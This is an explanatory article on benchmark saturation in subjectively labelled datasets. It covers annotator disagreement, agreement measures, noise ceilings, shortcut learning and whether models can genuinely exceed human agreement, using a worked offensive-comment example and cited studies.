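# Benchmark saturation on subjectively labelled datasets: noise ceilings, shortcuts and what a gain in score shows

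## What is a subjectively labelled benchmark, and when is it saturated?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A subjectively labelled benchmark takes its right answers from human judgments on a matter where people differ, such as whether a comment is offensive, a text is ironic, or one chatbot answer is better than another. The right answers in an arithmetic benchmark, by contrast, don't depend on opinion. Developers use subjectively labelled benchmarks to compare content filters, sentiment classifiers and language models. Scores typically rise for a while, level off near the rate at which people agree with one another, and sometimes pass it. It is hard to say what the rise shows about the models, because a model can match the recorded judgments without having learned to recognise what people were judging, and a few judgments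 per item are limited evidence of what people think.

### A running example

Suppose a research group collects 2,000 online comments and pays people, called annotators, to label each one offensive or not offensive, with three annotators per comment. The group trains models on 1,500 comments and keeps the other 500 as a test set. HateXplain is a similar real dataset, with 20,148 posts, three annotators per post, and the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts.

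The usual scoring rule needs one right answer per comment, so the group takes a majority vote and calls the result the gold label. A model's accuracy is the share of the 500 test comments on which its answer equals the gold label. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, call gold labels an idealisation, because the vote hides how divided the annotators were. A soft label keeps the division: a two-to-one vote becomes two thirds "offensive" and one third "not offensive". Let the votes on the test set fall like this:

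| Votes for "offensive" | Comments | Gold label | Soft label (share "offensive") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 75 | offensive | 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 75 | offensive | 0.67 |
| 1 of 3 | 75 | not offensive | 0.33 |
| 0 of 3 | 275 | not offensive | 0.00 |

A program that answers "not offensive" every time already scores 350 out of 500, or 70%.

Three annotators are also a small sample of all the people who could have labelled the dataset. The modal label is the one that the largest share of that population would give. If 60% of the population would call a comment offensive, its modal label is "offensive", but a majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators will produce the opposite gold label about 35% of the time.

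### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the rate at which two annotators give the same item the same label. For two of the three annotators, A and B, the 500 test comments divide as follows:

| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| A: not offensive | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

They agree on 400 comments, or 80%. Some of that would happen by luck. If each of them marked a random 30% of the comments offensive, both would say "offensive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and both would say "not offensive" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

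κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. It is also 0.52 in this example because every pair of annotators agrees equally often.

Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that these cut-offs are not generally accepted. Kappa also depends strongly on how rare a label is. If A and B each marked only 55 comments offensive, and five of those were the same, they would still agree on 80% of comments, but kappa would be slightly below zero. *HateBR* (2021) reports kappas of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.76 for the three pairs of annotators who marked Brazilian Instagram comments as offensive or not. Agreement was much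 lower, at 0.47, on how offensive a comment was.

High agreement does not show that the labels are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators can all misread the concept in the same way. For example, three annotators who treat every swear word as an insult will agree almost perfectly but mislabel a lot of friendly banter.

### Why annotators differ

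Two annotators may label the same comment differently because one of them slips, through tiredness or a misclick, or because the instructions are unclear, for instance about whether an insult aimed at a politician counts. They may also read the comment and the instructions correctly and still judge differently, which is genuine disagreement. Harvey and colleagues draw much the same distinctions from a review of 132 publications and ten interviews, and they add two further causes: items that contain too little information, and annotators who are unsuited to the task. These causes need different remedies. Training and screening reduce slips, and better instructions clear up ambiguity, but neither removes genuine disagreement unless the instructions rule out one of the two judgments.

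A two-to-one vote looks the same whatever caused the disagreement. One way to identify slips is to give the same annotator the same comment again some weeks later, since a slip probably won't recur and a settled judgment should. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build a statistical model on this idea, with separate terms for item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. Few dataset makers collect the repeat labels needed to separate stable tendencies from lapses cleanly. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported any such check.

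Without repeats, researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement in the disputed items. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,574 English tweets on which five annotators had split over offensiveness. A trained linguist attributed 1,699 of the splits (66%) mainly to the annotators' own sensibilities, 503 to ambiguous wording such as sarcasm, 360 to missing context, and 12 to carelessness. Swear words were a frequent trigger, because some annotators find a given word hurtful wherever it occurs and others hardly notice it. Carelessness is probably more common in other datasets, since the makers of this one had screened out poor annotators. Classifying the causes also takes judgment, and when a second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, the two reached a kappa of only 0.59.

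HateXplain provides a different kind of evidence, because its annotators highlighted the words that had decided their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Careless reading would not easily explain this overlap, although the paper concedes that three labels per post cannot rule out a slip in any single case. Judgments of answer quality look similar. The review *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences among model answers, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of that disagreement.

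Unclear instructions can still greatly reduce agreement between annotators. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators of 400 tweets agreed only moderately when they had no specific criteria, and some pairs came close to perfect agreement once they had them. The agreement figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing confusion and how much came from the criteria settling contested cases for the annotators.

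### Asking many more people

If annotators disagreed mostly by mistake, collecting more labels per item would reveal one clear answer and some stray labels. The best-known tests of this come from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). These judgements seem to depend less on taste than judgements of offensiveness do, so disagreement that persists among many annotators is stronger evidence that mistakes aren't the main cause.

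Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They then compared a single bell curve, which should fit if ratings vary only by noise around a true value, with a mixture of several curves, which should fit better if people fall into groups that judge the pair differently. They held back ten ratings per pair to test the predictions of both models. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture generally predicted the held-back ratings better.

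Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagree because a sentence on its own gives too little context. They found no sign that more context increased agreement. On a separate set of items, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs, though longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the rise.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. Annotators had to pass an entry test. About one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and annotators who scored below 75% on these checks were blocked. The dataset includes 3,113 items from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had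 chosen the gold label. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of a related task, which is to choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

With 100 votes, the majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the story items. The SNLI and MNLI items were hand-picked hard cases, and the changed labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. For example, one item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neutral", so the old gold label was a chance result of the small sample. Another item describes a person gliding under a huge parachute and asks whether the person is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50 on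 it, and more votes are unlikely to produce a meaningful gold label.

Contested items contain many errors as well as much genuine disagreement, often on the same item. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators relabelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written each one. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label no longer had the support of anyone who had given it. Some of these annotators may have changed their minds after reading each other's reasons, rather than made a mistake the first time. After the rejected labels were removed, items still had 1.5 labels on average.

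Models do worst on these items. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 were right about 90% of the time where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites figures for the tweets that Sandri and colleagues drew from. F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from about 0.91 where all five annotators agreed to 0.62 where they split three to two. In the running example, a model that gets all 350 unanimous comments right can improve only on the 150 split ones, where the gold label is least reliable.

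### Saturation and stagnation

People often call a benchmark saturated once scores stop rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and score close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. The ceiling is the highest expected score any model could reach on the given labels under the given scoring rule, and it may be well below 100% when annotators disagree.

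If the five best models score between 84% and 86% on the 500 comments, the gap between first and fifth is ten comments. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the benchmark has at least stagnated. It is saturated if the ceiling is 87%, but if the ceiling is 96%, a better model could still score clearly higher. In practice the ceiling is seldom known. Akhtar and colleagues, who found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, used the best observed score instead. This makes benchmarks comparable, but the top model then reaches the "ceiling" by definition, so the measure cannot show that no further gain is possible.

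Models can pass human level before a benchmark is saturated. In the example, two annotators agree on 80% of comments. Models scoring 81% and 90% both exceed that figure, but the 45-comment difference between them is enough to show which is better. This is why Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition. They add that human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently. Saturation can also be a good sign, because on a valid benchmark it can mean that models have mastered the task.

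### Target concept, artefact and shortcut

Whether they have mastered it depends on what the labels track. The target concept is the property that the benchmark's makers want to test, here offensiveness. An artefact is a feature that predicts the labels because of how the makers built the dataset. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines it more exactly as a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but would not in an ideal sample of the task. For example, if the research group found most of its offensive comments on football forums and most of its harmless ones on gardening forums, the names of football clubs would predict "offensive".

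A model that relies on club names has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions. Testing on 500 randomly held-out comments would not reveal a reliance on club names, because the names predict the labels there just as well as in the other 1,500. An artefact does not always lead to a shortcut, because a model may ignore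 it.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues can rely on nearly everyone sorting stars and moons by shape, but there is no such consensus about offensiveness. A swear word is evidence of offence in some comments but not in others, and annotators disagree about which are which. When a model gives the word heavy weight, it can therefore be unclear whether the model has taken a shortcut or has learned how one group of people judges.

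### Explaining a score that rises and then flattens

Suppose the best score on the 500 comments rises from 74% to 86% over three years and then stays there. The models may have learned to recognise offence as well as the labels allow, with most of the missing 14 points lost on comments whose labels were decided by two-to-one votes that could have gone the other way. The models may instead share a limitation, such as missing the same kinds of sarcasm because they all learned from similar text, in which case a different sort of model would raise the score again. They may also still be improving on a test too small to show it, since a gain of one point is only five comments. Or much of the rise may have come from artefacts, as successive models got better at using club names and swear words as cues, and the score levelled off once those cues could raise it no further.

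These explanations can be true at the same time. Eight points of a model's twelve-point gain might come from recognising insults better and four from using the names of football clubs as a cue, and its score would still be 86%.

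## How high can a model score when annotators disagree, and can it pass human agreement?

Whether 86% on the 500 comments is near the ceiling depends partly on whether the research group scores its models against one annotator's label, a majority vote or the soft label, because each sets a different limit. Researchers have often used the rate at which annotators agree with one another as the ceiling, without working out the limit for the labels they score against. Even unremarkable models can pass that rate, sometimes by a wide margin.

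### The ceiling under three scoring rules

Take a comment that 70% of the annotator population would call offensive. If the group picks one annotator at random and scores a model against that person's label, the answer "offensive" is right with probability 0.7 and "not offensive" with probability 0.3. Reading the comment more closely cannot improve on this, because the people on both sides have read the same comment. The best answer is the modal label, so over a whole test set:

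highest expected accuracy = average over items of the largest label probability

The least possible error on a benchmark scored this way is 1 minus this average, which statisticians call the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out that the formula contains only the label probabilities, so researchers can calculate it without training a model. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) interprets the same quantity as the average uncertainty of the labels. In practice, researchers have a few votes per item rather than the exact probabilities, so estimates for real datasets are less certain.

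A majority vote is easier to predict than one person's label. Suppose a share p of the population would give a comment its most common label, "offensive". A vote of three produces that label if all three annotators give it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 the total is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the best possible model matches the gold label 78.4% of the time. With 1,001 voters the gold label would almost certainly be "offensive", and the ceiling would be close to 100%, even though three people in ten would still reject that label. Extra voters don't raise the ceiling on an evenly divided comment, where no model can expect to score more than 50%.

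Scoring against soft labels lets a model answer with probabilities. The usual score is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labels people chose:

cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who give label k, and qₖ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' shares. It then equals −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, the entropy of the labels, which measures how divided the annotators are. For the 70–30 comment, this minimum is 0.61, reached when the model puts the probability of "offensive" at 70%. The penalty rises to 0.76 if the model puts it at 90% and to 1.39 at 99%, although accuracy is the same in all three cases.

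The group could subtract the entropy so that a perfect model scores zero. This doesn't quite work with three votes per comment, because the recorded share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even a model that correctly predicts a 70% share would differ from the recorded soft labels by an average of 0.21.

The limits for an item with two possible labels are:

| Share giving the modal label | Two annotators agree | Best accuracy against one annotator | Best accuracy against a majority of three | Best accuracy against a majority of five | Lowest cross-entropy |
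|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

These are expected values. A program that had memorised the test labels would score 100% on them, but it would score at or below the ceiling if other people relabelled the test items.

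The votes in the running example are consistent with different ceilings. Suppose everyone calls 50 of the comments offensive and 250 not offensive, and the population is evenly split on the other 200. Three annotators per comment would then produce, on average, exactly the recorded vote counts, and the ceiling against the gold label would be 80%. The same counts would also be typical if 76% of people found each of 172 comments offensive and 6% found each of the other 328 offensive, but the ceiling would then be about 94%. A score of 86% would be almost impossible in the first case, unless the model could predict these particular annotators' votes. In the second case, it would be about eight points below the ceiling.

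### Random errors make models look more alike

Disagreement also affects the scores of models well below the ceiling. The effect is easiest to calculate if every comment has a correct label and annotators depart from it only by mistake. Suppose that a recorded label is wrong with probability e, whatever the comment says and whatever the model answers. A model with true accuracy a matches the recorded label when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. (With only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same answer.) Therefore:

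observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

A gain of one point in true accuracy raises the observed score by only 1 − 2e points. With e = 0.2, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. The second model makes half as many mistakes but scores only three points higher. A perfect model would score 80%. If e were 0.5, the labels would be coin flips and every model would score 50%.

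Voting repairs some of the damage. A majority of three such labels is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

So an error rate of 20% per annotator becomes 10.4% per gold label. The two models would then score 81.7% and 85.6%, about four points apart.

The formula fails if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Random errors only shrink the differences between models' scores, but systematic errors can give the worse model the higher score. Suppose the gold label is wrong on 50 of the 500 comments, and all 50 are friendly banter that annotators marked offensive because of a swear word. A model that is right about every comment scores 90%, while one that marks the banter as offensive and is right about everything else scores 100%.

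### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

A model could be right on more than 80% of comments even if people agree with one another on only 80%. On the comment that 70% of annotators label "offensive" and 30% label "not offensive", two random annotators both choose "offensive" with probability 0.49 and both choose "not offensive" with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always predicts "offensive" agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time, because it never gives the minority label as annotators sometimes do.

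The same holds for any number of labels. Two annotators agree on an item with probability Σ pₖ², which is a weighted average of the pₖ and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Agreement therefore never exceeds the ceiling for scoring against one annotator. The two are equal only if, on every item, all the labels annotators use are equally common. When there are two labels and annotators agree 80% of the time, the ceiling against one annotator is between 80% and 89%.

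A model that labels every comment "offensive" has learned nothing about individual comments, and its kappa is zero. But a model can exceed human agreement even after correcting for chance. Suppose that half the comments are offensive to 70% of people and the other half to 30%. Two annotators still agree 58% of the time, and since each label is now equally common overall, their kappa is 0.16. A model that gives each comment its most common label agrees with a random annotator on 70% of comments, with a kappa of 0.40.

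If annotators depart from a correct label only through random errors, a model passes human agreement exactly when it is more accurate than a single annotator. Two annotators who each err with probability e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% for e = 0.2. A model's observed accuracy equals this figure when its true accuracy is 1 − e, so for e = 0.2 the model passes human agreement with any true accuracy above 80%.

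### Evidence from real systems and simulations

The belief that human agreement limits how high a model can score lasted for decades without much support. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that state it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cites a source. A professional literature search service could not find one either. The service then searched for counterexamples and found six among about 100 candidate papers. Together they described 20 systems that had scored above human agreement. The systems' median score was 0.836, against a median agreement of 0.75. One of the papers was on detecting lies in recordings of real trials, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance.

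The search was for counterexamples, so it cannot show how common they are. Most of the comparisons also set a system's F1 against the annotators' kappa, which, unlike F1, subtracts chance agreement. Boguslav and Cohen reply that the two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark names in running text. Their argument does not cover tasks with only a few labels, so some of the 20 systems might score below annotator agreement if both were measured the same way.

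*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) scored annotators and classifiers on the same measures to test the hypothesis that agreement approximates an upper bound for classifiers. The data were 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, labelled negative, neutral or positive. The Polish results seemed to fit. As the training set grew, the classifier levelled off at 0.536 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, just below the annotators' 0.571. But the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378 against an agreement of 0.367, and the German one also passed the annotators. Mozetič and colleagues attributed these cases to poor annotation and suggested that agreement below 0.4 is a bad guide to the difficulty of a task. This rule excludes the clearest counterexamples to the hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to Polish and Slovenian, where the classifiers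 passed the annotators on F1.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to find out when a model passes human agreement. In their simplest set-up, each item is a single random number, and two simulated annotators say "yes" with a probability that rises smoothly with that number. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns from the training labels. Over 100 runs, its average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. Because both annotators follow the same rule, the set-up is equivalent to one annotator labelling the test items twice, so a person's agreement with their own earlier labels isn't a ceiling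 either.

In the simulations, runs with higher agreement between annotators tended to have higher model scores, with a correlation of 0.48. If a researcher saw the same pattern across datasets, and every model at the time scored below human agreement, it would be plausible to believe that agreement was an upper limit on model scores.

Richie and colleagues then made the set-up more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", varied how consistent their answers were, and let them use a second piece of information that the model never received. They also tested a noisy version of the model, which sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities instead of always giving the more likely label. The model fell below human agreement in 8 of the 54 combinations. In all eight it lacked the second piece of information, and in seven it was also noisy. Different thresholds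 helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model passed human agreement in a case that resembles a decent real dataset, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and some information that the model lacked.

Richie and colleagues chose the amount of missing information so that both outcomes would occur, so eight out of 54 is not an estimate of how often real models fall short. A real model may also lack much more than one variable. In the running example, it might lack the information that two commenters are old friends, or that a phrase is a slur in one town. Annotators who know such things can agree with one another more than the model agrees with any of them.

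*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still describes human annotations as a "clear upper bound" on performance, but its combined human ranking scores a perfect 1.0 by construction, so no model could have beaten it. James notes that the assumption is under challenge now that language models often do the evaluating, and that models can be more consistent than people while reproducing systematic biases.

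### What "superhuman" can mean

A model that passes human agreement predicts an annotator's label better than another annotator's label does. Calling it superhuman suggests more than this, because the annotators were giving their own judgments rather than guessing what others would say. If asked what most people would think of the 70–30 comment, a perceptive annotator could answer "offensive" every time and do as well as the best model.

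The human score also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. On comments that split 70–30, an annotator agrees with one other annotator 58% of the time and with the majority vote of three other people 61% of the time. If the annotator is one of the three voters, agreement rises to 79%, because their own vote counts towards the gold label. The best possible model reaches 78.4% against the same gold label, so it would appear to fall slightly short of human performance. In the running example, the annotators agree with one another on 80% of comments, but each agrees with the gold label on an average of 90%.

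Combining annotators' labels by majority vote also raises the human score a model must beat. If annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would therefore beat a typical annotator but not a panel of five.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) used people and language models to record how research papers describe their annotation, and whether a model passed human agreement depended on the comparison. The best model agreed with the gold standard on 79.9% of labels, slightly more than the 79.2% on which two people agreed. In a more direct comparison, a model's raw agreement was lower than the human figure, at 74.8%, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was slightly higher (0.602 against 0.585). The result was clearer in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*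 (2026), where three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels and with a language-model pipeline on 95.7%.

Matching or exceeding human agreement shows little about a model's quality when that agreement is low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team classified what had become of scientific questions, for example whether later research had answered them, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Five language models had kappas between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team. They therefore agreed with the team at least as well as the non-expert did, but that level of agreement is too low for the labels to be reliable. The two most advanced models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, which suggests that they shared an interpretation of the task that neither the non-expert nor the professional team held.

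Human agreement is a more informative benchmark when the annotators are more careful. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All three, who were doctoral students in the field, labelled the texts independently, and 13 language models labelled them using the same written instructions. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model disagree, there is little reason to assume the person is right. Their design cannot rule out errors that people and models share.

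### Problems with human baselines

Many announcements of superhuman performance rest on weaker comparisons. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined how the makers of well-known language benchmarks measured human performance. On one benchmark, SuperGLUE, the top systems outscored people on six of the ten language-understanding tasks. But on almost all the tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, while systems answered all of it. The worst case was a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the human score came from 100 items, or 3% of the test set.

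The methods also varied by task. Some human scores came from a majority vote of five people, and another was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with no reported rate for some tasks. The lowest rate was for a reading task on which systems clearly beat humans, so part of that lead may reflect hurried work. Other gaps may come from wrong gold labels. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold answer to whether it is bad to wash one's hair with shower gel is "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong there, but a system may get the point by learning a pattern in the training labels.

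Not all of these flaws favour machines, since combining five people's votes gives humans an advantage that a single system lacks. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence does not establish whether performance is superhuman.

### Certifying that a model beats the average annotator

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a rigorous way to test whether a model is right more often than the average annotator. It assumes that every item has a correct label that nobody observes, and uses two inequalities to make the comparison without that label.

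The annotators' agreement rate limits how accurate they can be. Suppose each annotator is right with probability h, and one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right, and therefore agree, with probability at least h², so h is at most the square root of the agreement rate. In the running example, the average annotator is right on at most √0.80, or about 89.4%, of comments. The strict version of the proof includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves in the average, which raises the limit to 93.1% when there are three annotators.

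Xu and colleagues use the model's ordinary score against the gold labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This bound holds if, on items where the gold label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the wrong label. Flipping gold labels at random satisfies this condition, and in that case a model with 95% true accuracy scored only 77%. If the model's score is higher than the upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

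Xu and colleagues applied the test to results published up to 2020. On SNLI, with 10,000 test items and five annotators each, the limit for the average annotator was 87.9%, or 90.4% on the strict version. The SemBERT model had scored 91.9%, and the confidence that it beat the average annotator was more than 99.9%. On a dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative, the limit was 93.9% and the best model had scored 97.1%, but the test set had only 1,821 items and the confidence was at most 62%. When sentences from the same source were labelled with five grades of sentiment instead of two, the best model scored 59.1%, below the limit of 66.0%.

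The certificate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Xu and colleagues found that they held on two artificial tasks, in which people named the most common colour or shape in a picture. Anyone can find the correct answer to such tasks by counting. Where annotators share a mistaken habit, as with the friendly banter, a model trained on their labels may well repeat the wrong label more often than it gives the right one. Its score would then overstate its accuracy, and the certificate could be false. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trustworthy labels to check the assumptions.

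Genuine disagreement is a deeper difficulty because there may be no correct label for the annotators to miss. The group could define a comment's correct label as its most common one. A certificate would then mean that the model predicts the majority view better than a typical person's own opinion does. This is useful for a content filter meant to follow majority opinion, but it doesn't show a better understanding of offence.

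### Human scores measured on the same items

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch in test items by giving people and models the same ones. It tested 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The 16 datasets covered classification, grouping texts by topic, ranking search results and rating how similar two sentences are. Some came in several languages, making 26 tests in all. People averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. Only three models scored higher than the people.

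The averages combine datasets where people did much better than the best model with datasets where they did much worse. Arabic speakers identified the sentiment of Arabic texts with 95.0% accuracy, against 77.5% for the best model, and people also led on Russian and Norwegian sentiment. On a dataset of English messages, each labelled with one of six emotions, people matched the gold label 45.8% of the time and the best model 75.4%. The two annotators' kappa on these messages was 0.39. Many of the messages are hard to classify. For example, one whose writer feels "very indecisive and spontaneous" is labelled as fear.

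El Assadi and colleagues observe that models tend to outperform people most where people agree least. They take this as a sign that the models are reproducing arbitrary labelling patterns, and they suggest that benchmark makers rewrite or drop tasks with a kappa below 0.4. They acknowledge that some disagreement is natural variation in judgment and not a flaw in the dataset.

The pattern also has a more innocent explanation. When annotators are unanimous, a model that always gives the most common label agrees with a random annotator no more often than another human does. With two labels, the model's lead over a human grows to 12.5 percentage points when annotators split 75–25, then shrinks as the split becomes even. A model that had learned what most people think would therefore also have its largest lead over individual annotators on many contested tasks.

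The human scores in HUME are also rough. Each test had between 20 and 50 items and one or two annotators, all of them men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. The original annotation guidelines were often unavailable, so El Assadi and colleagues wrote instructions from the descriptions in the dataset papers. In the classification tasks, a small classifier on top of each embedding model learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up the conventions behind the gold labels. The annotators had no such examples. Some of the 30-point gap on emotions may come from this difference rather than from the models' better grasp of what the writers felt, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

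## How is the ceiling of a real dataset estimated, and how firm is the estimate?

A real dataset has only a few votes per item, so researchers have to estimate the label shares that determine its ceiling. With three to five annotators per item, different estimation methods can give such different ceilings that a benchmark looks saturated under one method and far from saturated under another.

### The bias from few annotators

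If people are evenly divided over whether a comment is offensive, the lowest possible error rate against one random annotator's label is 50%. The obvious way to estimate this rate, taking the share of a few annotators who gave the less common label, gives too low a figure on average. Three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, which gives one third. The average estimate is therefore 25%, half the true value.

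Chance errors don't cancel out here, because the estimate uses the smaller share, whichever label that happens to be. On an evenly divided comment, a chance swing in either direction makes people look more united than they are. The bias is much smaller when one label has a clear lead:

| Share giving the modal label | True least error | Average estimate, 3 annotators | Average estimate, 5 annotators | Average estimate, 50 annotators |
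|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

In the running example, the votes on the 500 comments give an estimated least error of 10%, or a ceiling of 90% against one annotator. But the true ceiling would be 80% if, as in the earlier example, the population were evenly split on 200 of the comments. Adding more comments with three votes each would not correct the estimate, because it would be biased in the same way for every contested comment.

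### Averaging the smaller share

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* turns this simple estimate into a general method for questions with two possible labels. Researchers average the smaller label share over all the items, which they can do without access to the items. The paper proves that the result is right on average if the shares are exact and generally biased if they are noisy. It also shows that researchers can remove the bias if they know which label the population favours on each item. They then average the share of the other label, so that chance swings cancel out. On contested items, however, researchers usually don't know which label is favoured.

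*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that having a limited number of votes per item can only bias the estimate of the lowest achievable error downwards, which makes the ceiling look too high. On evenly divided items, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so quadrupling the number of annotators only halves it. The bias shrinks much faster where one label clearly leads. The method is therefore fairly reliable for photographs of cats and lorries with 50 labels each, but not for contested comments with three labels each.

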